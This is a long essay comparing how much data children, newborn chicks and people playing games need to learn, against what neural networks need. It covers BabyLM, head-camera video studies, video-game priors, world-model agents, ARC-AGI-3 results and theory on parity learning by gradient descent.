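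Child-directed speech has been no more useful than child-like order. The 2025 Strict-Small winner trained on none. The 2024 winner's training text came in equal thirds from the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a larger language model. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a large language model summarise the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score 11 points above their baseline and put them first in the 2026 multilingual track. A summary by a model trained on trillions of words carries some of what that model learned about which facts and phrasings matter. The result therefore no longer measures what a network can learn from a child's input, even though the word count stays within the limit.

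Bazin and colleagues also object that most winning entries fill in masked words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener hasn't yet heard the rest of the sentence. They add that people can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical without seeing the wrong version beside it, which is harder than choosing between two. In Bazin and colleagues' survey, models trained on realistic corpora generally stay below human level on grammar tests. This reading is more cautious than that of the organisers, who expected in 2023 that models would reach human level within a few years.

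### Video from a child's head

A camera on a child's head records something much closer to what the child receives. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on such video from three young children, with no labels and no built-in assumptions about objects. The networks turned each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the lists for pictures of the same kind of thing were similar enough to be useful. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake trained a separate network on each child's video and again obtained representations useful for a broad range of visual tasks, so pooling video from several children was not necessary.

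In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on both images and words, using 61 hours of recordings from one boy, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model has one network for video frames and another for transcribed speech. Training makes the representation of a frame similar to that of whatever an adult was saying at that moment, and dissimilar to those of other remarks. If someone says "look at the ball" while a ball is in view, that moment alone doesn't show which object "ball" refers to, because the frame also contains a rug and a chair. Over many such moments, the word "ball" coincides with balls more often than with rugs, so training brings the representations of the word and of frames containing balls closer together.

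The model learned many of the words for things in Sam's daily life and could apply some of them to pictures of objects it hadn't been trained on. It made plenty of mistakes, and Anna Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that it struggled to name objects in unfamiliar scenes. Children start to link words with objects at six to nine months, so this is one of the first language skills. By 25 months, most children are joining words into short phrases, which the model can't do.

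By LeCun's estimate of waking hours, Sam was awake for over 6,000 hours in those nineteen months, so the model had about 1% of his experience. Brenden Lake, the senior author, said in Scientific American that today's models could generalise from less input than they get. That seems right for matching common nouns with pictures.

In some ways, however, the model had an easier problem than Sam, since it received written words while he had to pick words out of a stream of sound. In other ways its problem was harder, because it saw only still frames and could not follow a pointing finger or pick up the ball. No one knows how much of the other 99% of his experience Sam needed to learn the same words, so the study can't show which learned more efficiently. It does make it hard to maintain that a learner needs innate assumptions specific to words and objects to make any progress with data like these.

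### One chick, one object

To compare a brain and a network on equal data, a researcher has to control everything the animal has ever seen. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks are suitable because they can walk on their first day, need no parent, and can go straight from a dark incubator into a chamber where screens provide everything there is to see.

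Later work builds on an experiment in which Justin Wood raised each chick alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object was a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous thing they see, so each came to treat the shape as its companion. In the second week, one screen showed this shape from a familiar or new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar shape. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with its companion than with the other shape. Wood made this hard by choosing two shapes such that turning one can change the image more than replacing it with the other. The chicks still recognised their companion from the familiar range of angles and from all eleven new ones.

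Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers on simulated views from the chamber where real chicks had been raised. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it, and recorded 80,000 images from its head, at ten a second, for each of the four conditions in which the real chicks had grown up. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and learns which squares to relate to each other. Convolutional networks, the older design, have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Many researchers think transformers need more data because they lack this assumption.

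The training used no labels. Instead, it made the representation of each frame similar to those of the next two, which cover about 300 milliseconds, and different from those of other frames. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities to the next two frames, and s_k stands for the similarity to each of the other frames in the batch, those two included, the loss is

−ln [ (e^(s₁/0.5) + e^(s₂/0.5)) / Σ e^(s_k/0.5) ]

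If a batch has two neighbouring frames and two unrelated ones, and the network gives all four a similarity of 0.9, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. Lowering the similarity of the unrelated frames to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.18. When the object turns a few degrees between frames, the network can lower its loss by giving both views nearly the same representation. Repeated over the whole recording, this links views that look quite different.

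Next, Pandey and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two shapes apart from its representations. They used labelled images from eleven of the twelve ranges of angles and tested on the twelfth. Networks of every size did as well as the chicks or better. Those with three, six or nine layers scored about the same, and the smallest, with one layer, scored lower. Scores rose steadily as the number of training images went from none to 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000, and the larger networks needed no more images than the smaller ones. Earlier work from the same laboratory, including *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), had trained convolutional networks on the same kind of input, and they too learned to solve the chicks' task.

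At ten images a second, 80,000 images are 2 hours and 13 minutes of experience, about 1% of the chick's week. The network made 100 passes over them, or 222 hours, more than the 168 in a week. So it received far fewer distinct views than the chick, but its total exposure was probably at least as long. Neither figure suggests that gradient descent needs thousands of times more data than a bird's brain for this task.

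The classifier is the weak point of this comparison. It learned from 11,000 labelled images of both shapes from nearly every side, whereas the chick had no labels and, before the test, had seen one shape from one range of angles. A good score therefore shows that the network's representations contain the information needed to recognise the shape, but not that the network can recognise it unaided. Pandey and colleagues also planned a version closer to the chick's situation, in which the classifier trains on one range and is tested on the other eleven, but the match with the chicks that they report first comes from the easier version.

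The scoring also puts the chick at a disadvantage. A classifier is trained only to give correct answers, whereas a chick may recognise its companion and still approach the unfamiliar object, which counts as an error. The chicks' score is therefore a lower limit on what they could recognise. Imprinting also gives the chick an inherited drive to treat one object as important and to act on what it has learned. The network lacks this drive, and the labels stand in for it. The experiment supports the view that ordinary gradient descent can learn to see an object from about as little experience as a newborn brain needs, but it leaves open how a network could learn from the same week of experience how to behave towards that object.

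### Distorted pictures

People recognise objects in noisy or distorted images better than networks traditionally have, and networks have caught up mainly by training on ever larger datasets. To test whether people's robustness also comes from large amounts of data, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann compared children of several ages with adults and networks in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022). Young children were already close to adult level, whereas they should have done badly and improved with age if robustness came from a lifetime of visual experience.

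The paper also estimates how many images a child could have seen, which depends on what counts as an image. A five-year-old has been awake for about 20,000 hours. Counting one image per glance, at three glances a second, gives 216 million. Counting one a minute, on the grounds that most glances at a kitchen add nothing new, gives 1.2 million. A network that makes 90 passes over a million photographs processes 90 million images, which is fewer than the child's total on the first count and far more on the second.

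By any measure, a 25-year-old has had at least five times as much visual experience as a five-year-old, but is only slightly more robust. Either the learning that matters ends early, or robustness depends on something other than the number of images. It may depend on the kind of images, because a child watches things move, turn and pass behind one another, while most networks in such comparisons learn from separate photographs. The study didn't hold the data fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the images from a difference in how children and networks learn. A network trained on head-camera video would make a fairer comparison.

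### Feedback, movement and size

Children talk to adults, who respond, and in 2025 BabyLM had a track in which a small network could likewise learn from a larger one's reactions. The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (2025), had the small network continue a story and a Llama model with 8 billion weights grade the result for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning then favoured the kinds of continuation that got good grades. The small network averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of the plain GPT-2 in the Strict track. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a network on dialogue and then rewarded it for suitable replies. Its best version scored 56% on BLiMP, not far above guessing and well below the baseline's 72%, though it tracked the contents of boxes better than the baseline did. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and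 Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in the interaction track beat the best ones in the Strict track, and the organisers have since merged the two.

A grade for a whole story contains very little information, like the thousand right-or-wrong scores for a mathematics problem. A parent who hears "doggie" and answers "no, that's a cat" supplies the right word while the child is looking at the cat. The 2025 interaction baseline was closer to this, since its teacher rewrote the small network's sentences. It scored 54.1, about the same as the winner. That may be due to the training method or the teacher, but it doesn't support the idea that feedback is the main thing missing from a network's training.

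None of these networks controlled what they were shown, either. Sam's head movements determined what one network saw, and the network that learned from the virtual chick's camera did not steer the chick around its chamber. Learning from Sam's view could help a network, because it benefits from a child's curiosity, or hold it back, because the things that puzzled Sam may not have been the ones it could learn most from.

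The networks are also far smaller than a human brain. The 2026 Strict-Small baselines have 31 million and 124 million weights, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, about a million times the number of weights in the larger baseline. Within this range, network size has had no consistent effect. *Looped GPT-BERT* scored 71% on BLiMP with only 12 million weights, while the 124-million-weight GPT-2 scored 65%. In 2023, Warstadt and colleagues found that some entrants gained from larger networks and others did well with very small ones. But Edman and Fraser list a larger network among the changes that put them in first place.

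## Prior knowledge and planning: evidence from games

Researchers can compare how many actions or minutes people and programs need to learn the same video game. This comparison doesn't account for what each player knew beforehand. To find out how much that knowledge matters, researchers can redraw a game so that ordinary knowledge no longer helps people, or write a program that starts with some of the same knowledge.

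### Hiding the cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) took the first approach in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which a figure climbs platforms and ladders to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers then changed one kind of cue at a time, and 120 new people played each version.

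| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder took an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in the empty space hid where one could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things looked attractive, and useful things dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures filled the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
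| Coloured blocks covered every platform, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues disappeared together | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly all players fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first, so people had been using the pictures to decide where to go. Players did better when they couldn't tell what the objects were than when they couldn't tell where the objects were. With all the visual cues gone, they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

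The redrawn games might have been harder to take in regardless of what a player knew. To check this, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning program on redrawn versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The program had no built-in knowledge of keys or ladders, and it explored because it got a bonus for reaching situations it had predicted badly. Hiding meanings, objects or footholds made no significant difference to its performance, but hiding resemblance nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. The researchers think this is because it used a convolutional network, which processes similar patches of an image in the same way wherever they appear. This design gave the program one of the human priors, which stopped being useful when resemblance was hidden.

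A commenter on the LessWrong post concluded from results like these that human learning probably resembles known algorithms, since people stop being impressive once their priors no longer help. The results support only part of this conclusion. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Hiding all visual cues slowed people elevenfold on the larger game. If it slowed them as much on the smaller one, the program would still need over 100 times as many actions as they did.

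Some of that remaining gap must come from prior knowledge too, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program was also a poor representative of gradient descent, since later programs learn from far less play.

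Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the second approach and wrote a program called EMPA that begins with some of what people know. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and collisions, instead of pixels. It assumes that a short set of rules determines how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and which kind has to disappear for the player to win or lose. With ten kinds of object, there are over 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules,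 but the answers to about 125 well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to identify one of them.

EMPA gives each set of rules a probability according to how well it explains the play so far. If the player's figure touches a red block and dies, EMPA immediately infers that red blocks kill, because it assumes that objects of one kind always behave alike. It explores by planning routes that bring together kinds of object that haven't yet touched. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates sequences of actions to find one that wins. To make the search manageable, it sets subgoals, such as reaching a key, and favours steps that bring it closer to them.

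Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, all drawn as plain coloured blocks. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program that starts from scratch, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the other three.

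The comparison with DDQN exaggerates the gap, because people finish most of these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN is still moving at random. The comparison with people slightly favors EMPA, which did not have to find the objects in an image. Its rules are also written in a language designed for games of this type, so a good description was nearly always available. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the program's assumptions fit less well.

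Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about whether EMPA is relevant. One objected that it isn't a deep learning program and so provides no evidence about deep learning. Another replied that if an ordinary method of inference matches people once it has good priors, then much of human efficiency must come from priors. That seems right, but priors about objects weren't enough on their own, because EMPA also had to use them to decide what to try. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with random exploration, or removed its planning shortcuts, it failed about as often as DDQN.

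### Learning to predict the game

A program can also use a small amount of play to train a world model of the game by gradient descent, then practise using the model's predictions. People probably do something similar. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 paper, conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no further learning. The player could plan for any goal by predicting what each move does, but would have to start again if they had only learned which moves score points.

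*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that works in a loop. It plays a little and stores what happened. One network condenses each screen into a list of numbers, and another takes that list and an action and learns to predict the next list and the reward. Before each move, the program searches for the best action by using the second network to predict where several possible actions would lead. It then trains a third network, the policy, to suggest the chosen action directly next time. Each search therefore starts from better suggestions than the last, and training on the new play makes the predictions more accurate.

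The program can't simulate every game to the end, so a value function estimates the reward still to come. Suppose it simulates two steps, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the value function gives the resulting position a value of 5. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the estimate for the starting position is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95. The program averages many such estimates and trains the value function to match the average. It also searches again from positions in its stored play, using its latest networks, so it can learn in the second hour from a move it made in the first ten minutes.

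Atari 100k tests this kind of learning on 26 games, allowing 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each. On its scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score on 15 games. The mean is high partly because of a few games such as Breakout, where EfficientZero V2 did almost 14 times as well as the human. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that also plans with a learned model, had a median of 0.23 from the same amount of play.

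Both programs learn by gradient descent, so the more than fivefold rise in the median came from better use of the same two hours, not from a new update rule. A larger network and more frequent training on stored play can also achieve this without planning. A program called BBF, which uses both and has no world model, reached a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92.

EfficientZero V2 scored far below the human in several games. It scored about 100 points against nearly 70,000 in Private Eye and about 2,000 against 42,000 in Seaquest, and it also fell far short in Hero and Frostbite. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, it scored zero, although several older programs do fairly well. The LessWrong author points out that many of the hard games give rewards rarely and only after long sequences of actions. A person who sees the road guesses that the goal is to cross it, but a program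 that has never received a reward has no basis for planning to reach the other side, even if it predicts the traffic well.

Two hours is still long by human standards. According to Tsividis and colleagues, people become competent at such games in a few minutes, while programs without a world model used to take tens or hundreds of hours.

Minecraft, a game set in a large three-dimensional world, is a harder test. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the program DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human examples within 100 million steps. If each step is one tick of the game's clock, which runs at 20 ticks a second, that is about 58 days of nonstop play.

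Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, more than a year of full-time work. It first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, and finally practised within its own predictions of the game. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes.

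These results are far below an experienced player's, but the alternatives did worse. VPT, an earlier program from OpenAI, learned by imitation from about 100 times as much video and rarely got further than making sticks. Hafner and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general model already trained on text and images, to imitate the same recorded play. It made an iron pickaxe only 11% of the time. So general pretraining helped less here than learning to predict this game.

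Most of what Dreamer 4 learned came from watching video. When the researchers kept the record of key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of the video, it predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as it did with the full record, depending on the measure. A person can also learn a lot from watching someone else play before touching the controls.

### Whether imagined games count as experience

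Byrnes thinks that counting only real play misses something important. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million games as a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that a person imagining a game gives little attention to the world, so imagination replaces sensory data instead of adding to it. He agrees that such techniques help engineers who have plenty of computing power and little data, but he considers them somewhat off-topic in a comparison of brains with networks.

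If sample efficiency means how much data a learner needs from the world, imagined games don't count against a program. It generates them from what it has already learned, so they contain no new information about the rules. But Byrnes is asking how much a learner gets from each experience, and by that measure the programs still look wasteful. In its robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 generates 32 imagined states for each decision, or 3.2 million over 100,000 decisions, not counting the repeated searches through old play. At the Atari pace of about 15 decisions a second, a person would have to imagine 480 states a second to match that ratio.

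A commenter asked Byrnes whether people might run such simulations mostly subconsciously and many times faster than real life. Byrnes didn't find that plausible. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* suggests that the brain might train itself while dreaming or resting, when imagination displaces little sensory data. That would answer his point about attention, but it doesn't show that the brain simulates nearly as much experience as these programs do.

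People may not need to imagine every action. The same commenter thinks that people plan in larger steps, such as "get some wood" or "find iron", so a single imagined step can stand for minutes of play. A diamond in Minecraft is 24,000 actions away but perhaps only a dozen of these larger steps. The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a list of intermediate tasks to follow, so it did not find the larger steps itself.

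### Models that arrive already trained

The programs discussed so far learned each game from little or nothing. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests what a fully trained system can do with a game it has never seen (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with a few possible actions and at least six levels. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents that act on purpose.

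The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. A system that matches the human count on a level gets full credit, and above that count the credit falls with the square of the ratio. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, and thinking between moves doesn't count against the score.

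People can solve all of the games. In March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to connect any company's model to the games. Low scores probably come mostly from levels that a model never finishes. If a model instead solved every level with the same inefficiency, the March score would correspond to about 14 times as many actions as people take, and the September score to a quarter more.

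Astra did even better, scoring 99.9%, with the Provider Adapter, a second harness that uses features of the company's own software. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. A person remembers the previous level without special software, so the poor results of earlier models may partly reflect forgetting rather than slow learning.

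ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. Astra described each game to itself as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. EMPA used similar rules, but its designers had supplied the language. *Schema* (2026) describes another agent that works out the rules of these games and expresses them as a program. Tsividis and colleagues had left open whether a system with less built-in structure could learn to work this way, and Astra apparently has.

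*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that how well systems do depends more on perception than on planning. The ARC Prize designers meant to test reasoning, but a person looking at the screen sees a few shapes, while a model that receives the grid as 4,096 numbers must first find them. If the paper is right, earlier models were somewhat like Dubey's players when coloured blocks hid the objects, and their scores understated how well they could learn.

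Neither harness changes the model's weights, so everything Astra learns about a game comes from adapting to its input. If gradient descent is compared to evolution, as some people propose, this adaptation is the right thing to compare with human learning, and Astra now does about as well as people. The result doesn't change the comparison between trillions of training tokens and a child's few hundred million words, which is the relevant one for those who compare pretraining to childhood. It does weaken Patel's argument that a trained model needs far more data than a person to learn each further skill, at least for small puzzle games.

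This weakens the argument less if Astra had practised on many similar games. ARC Prize believes that companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. A company could model thousands of new games on the public ones, and an AI trained on those would start a hidden game with much more relevant experience than a person has. OpenAI may not have done this, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

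### Skills that evolution never met

If people learn fast mainly because evolution prepared them, they should learn fast only in areas that mattered to their ancestors. Sutskever grants that vision may be such an area. He told Patel that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had seen little of the world beyond his parents' house. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which he takes as a sign that their learning ability probably reflects "not so much a complicated prior" as something more fundamental.

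Dubey's experiment is a good test of this argument because platform games are as recent as programming. People finished one in under two minutes, but took eleven times as long when the pictures no longer fitted what they knew about objects. Dubey and colleagues also note that the priors that mattered most are among the earliest to appear in infancy. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity between three and five months. A skill can therefore be too recent to have evolved and still depend on knowledge that evolved long ago or that children acquire early. Programming and mathematics may depend on such knowledge too, for example when a programmer thinks of a variable as a box that holds something.

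Sutskever also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks AI models resemble the first student. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that such students just have "it". But the student also had years of school before those 100 hours. Four hours of mathematics a week, forty weeks a year for ten years, comes to 1,600 hours, not counting what the student learned about language and argument.

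Transfer from general knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because models have more general knowledge than any student, yet companies still train them on every competition problem they can find, plus variations. Sutskever thinks a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. If so, people's knowledge transfers better, which itself needs explaining. People might learn better from the start, inherit a way of organising what they learn, or benefit from having acted in the world instead of only reading about it. How quickly they learn programming is compatible with all three explanations.

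Sutskever claimed in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Ten months later, Astra learned unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. If practice on similar games doesn't explain that result, his claim is now too strong for small puzzles. It may still be true of mathematics and programming, but the evidence there is how much data companies use, not a controlled comparison. Researchers could make such a comparison by teaching people and models a new branch of algebra in unfamiliar notation, much as Dubey and colleagues redrew their game, and counting the worked examples each needs.

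## The gradient update: what theory proves and what synapses might do instead

EfficientZero V2 and ELC-BERT got more from the same data without changing the gradient update, and a better update might have helped further. Theorists have worked out how much data or computation gradient descent needs on certain artificial problems, and some neuroscientists have proposed other rules that synapses might follow.

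### One example at a time

Suppose a network with two weights has to learn the prices of apples and pears from the totals on receipts. For a basket x, it predicts a total of w·x, the sum of each fruit's quantity times the network's weight for that fruit. Both weights start at 3. One receipt, for two apples and a pear, totals 9, which the network predicts correctly. Another, for one apple and two pears, totals 12, but the network predicts 9, an error of 3.

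If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step with learning rate η adds η × error × x to the weights. The step reduces the error on x by the fraction η|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared quantities, here 1 + 4 = 5. It also changes the prediction for any other basket x′ by η × error × (x·x′). For these two baskets, x·x′ is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

At η = 0.002, each step removes 1% of the error, so the first step reduces it from 3 to 2.97, and halving the error takes about 69 steps on the same receipt. At η = 0.2, one step removes the whole error by raising the apple price to 3.6 and the pear price to 4.2. But the network now predicts 11.4 for the first receipt, which it used to get right. This side effect is called interference. At both learning rates, each unit of error removed from the second receipt adds 0.8 to the error on the first. Small steps help only because updates on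 other examples can counteract the interference before it grows.

Interference can also be useful, because if x·x′ were always zero, learning one receipt would never help with a new basket, even though it would also never worsen the fit to another receipt. The same formula describes a small step in a deep network, with x replaced by a list of how strongly the output depends on each weight.

The true prices are 2 for an apple and 5 for a pear. A learner that remembered the first receipt could reach them in one step by taking 1 off the apple and adding 2 to the pear, because that keeps the total for two apples and a pear at 9. A plain gradient step can't do this because it uses only the current example, but gradient descent finds the same prices if it alternates between the receipts. Each full step leaves the other receipt with 80% of the previous error, and after 26 steps both errors are below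 0.01. Gradient descent therefore needs more steps but no more receipts, so on this problem it wastes data only if the network is allowed to look at each receipt just once.

### Rules that averages barely reveal

Other problems are much harder for gradient descent. The standard example is parity, where each input is a string of n bits, only a hidden set of positions counts, and the label is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. With n = 3, if 010 is even, the second position doesn't count. If 110 and 011 are both odd, the first and third positions do. Each example gives an equation about which positions count, and elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves them. Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that this takes a few more than n examples.

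Gradient descent works by finding small improvements, and there are almost none to find when the target is a parity function. Two parities that differ in even one position agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with 49 of 50 positions right is no more accurate than a coin flip.

Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), studied a learner that never sees individual examples. It can only ask how often something is true of them, such as "how often is the third bit 1 and the label odd?", and the answers are accurate only to within some tolerance. He proved that no such learner can find parities efficiently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why. With tolerance τ, each query can test only about 1/τ² of the 2^n possible parities on n bits. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 out of 10^30, so the learner would need about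 10^26 queries.

A gradient averaged over a large dataset is a collection of such averages, and rounding or noise in the calculation plays the part of the tolerance. Abbe and Sandon proved a similar limit for networks of any design and any starting weights. They compared training on the true labels with training on labels from coin flips, and showed that a little noise at each step hides the difference between the two gradients. For a random parity, their bound is

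accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) × (1/m + 2^(−n))^(1/4)

Here m is the number of examples in a batch, σ is the amount of noise, and J is the total size of the steps that training would take on the coin-flip labels. With 100 bits and batches of unlimited size, the last factor is about 3 × 10^(−8), so the network can hardly beat guessing unless it takes an enormous number of steps or the noise is tiny. With one example per batch, the factor is about 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

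Ordinary training can fail with small batches too. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 grids of 13 by 13 squares. Each square was randomly black or white, and each grid was labeled by whether its number of black squares was even. After up to 80 passes through the data, the network had learned its training grids but did no better than guessing on new ones. Elimination would have found the rule from fewer than 200 grids.

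However, this compares gradient descent with algebra, not with a brain. Few people who saw the same grids without an explanation would find the rule, and those who did would already know about counting and even numbers. Elimination is also fragile, because one wrong label can spoil the whole solution. Kearns proved that a learner can efficiently find any rule it could find efficiently from statistical queries, even when random errors affect up to nearly half the labels. Practically every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned from statistical queries, with parity as the notable exception. A brain with noisy senses and neurons may do well to rely on averages, even if that leaves it unable to learn parities.

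On natural problems, a partial solution usually does better than chance. In an example from Abbe and Sandon, the objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. An untrained network probably computes something that correlates slightly with that pixel, so training can start from there. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) tested networks on a parity of three hidden variables, with inputs that fell into clusters reflecting those variables. Beyond a certain number of input features, adding more hardly changed the number of examples the networks needed. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a hard target always exists for full-batch gradient descent, but notes that most targets may be easy.

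Some problems that are hard for gradient descent resemble ones people can solve. Abbe and Sandon expect it to struggle with checking sums in which unfamiliar symbols stand for the digits. A person could solve this as a puzzle, reasoning from one correct sum to the next. But that reasoning is closer to what a trained model does with its prompt than to a change of weights, so it isn't clear evidence that synapses use a better learning rule than gradient descent.

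### How gradient descent can imitate other learners

Abbe and Sandon also report a result that seems to contradict the first. If training uses one example per step and the designer chooses the starting weights, gradient descent can efficiently learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities.

The proof builds a network that works as a computer. Some parts carry out the steps of the algorithm and are designed so that training doesn't change them. Other parts serve as memory, where a gradient step stores a value by changing particular weights by a controlled amount. A correct prediction produces no gradient, so it couldn't store a value. Abbe and Sandon solve this by adding some randomness. The starting weights don't depend on which parity the network will have to learn, and the scheme still works with a moderate amount of noise.

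Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extended this result to larger batches in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. One example in a batch of b changes the average gradient by about 1/b, so coarse rounding can wipe out its contribution. They proved that gradient descent can imitate any learner if gradients range from −1 to 1 and the rounding unit is smaller than 1/(8b), which is 0.0025 for a batch of 50. With a rounding unit of ρ and batches much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a learner that relies on statistical queries. Both limits matter in practice because engineers often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision.

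The full-batch result is the most relevant to sample efficiency. If every step uses the same m examples and the rounding unit is below 1/(8m), gradient descent can imitate any method that learns from m examples, using only those m examples. So if a computer could run the brain's learning procedure in a reasonable time, some network trained by gradient descent could learn just as well from the same data. That would contradict the strongest claim about gradient descent, that no network it trains could ever match a person's sample efficiency.

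The theorem doesn't help anyone build such a network, though, because the designer has to write the good algorithm into the starting weights, and gradient descent then supplies little more than the memory. Abbe and Sandon grant that there may be no practical reason to train a network this way. An animal's inherited wiring could play a similar part to the starting weights, but nobody knows what algorithm it would contain. Because of the theorem, a proof that gradient descent wastes data also needs assumptions about the starting weights, the batches or the precision.

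### The cost of seeing each example once

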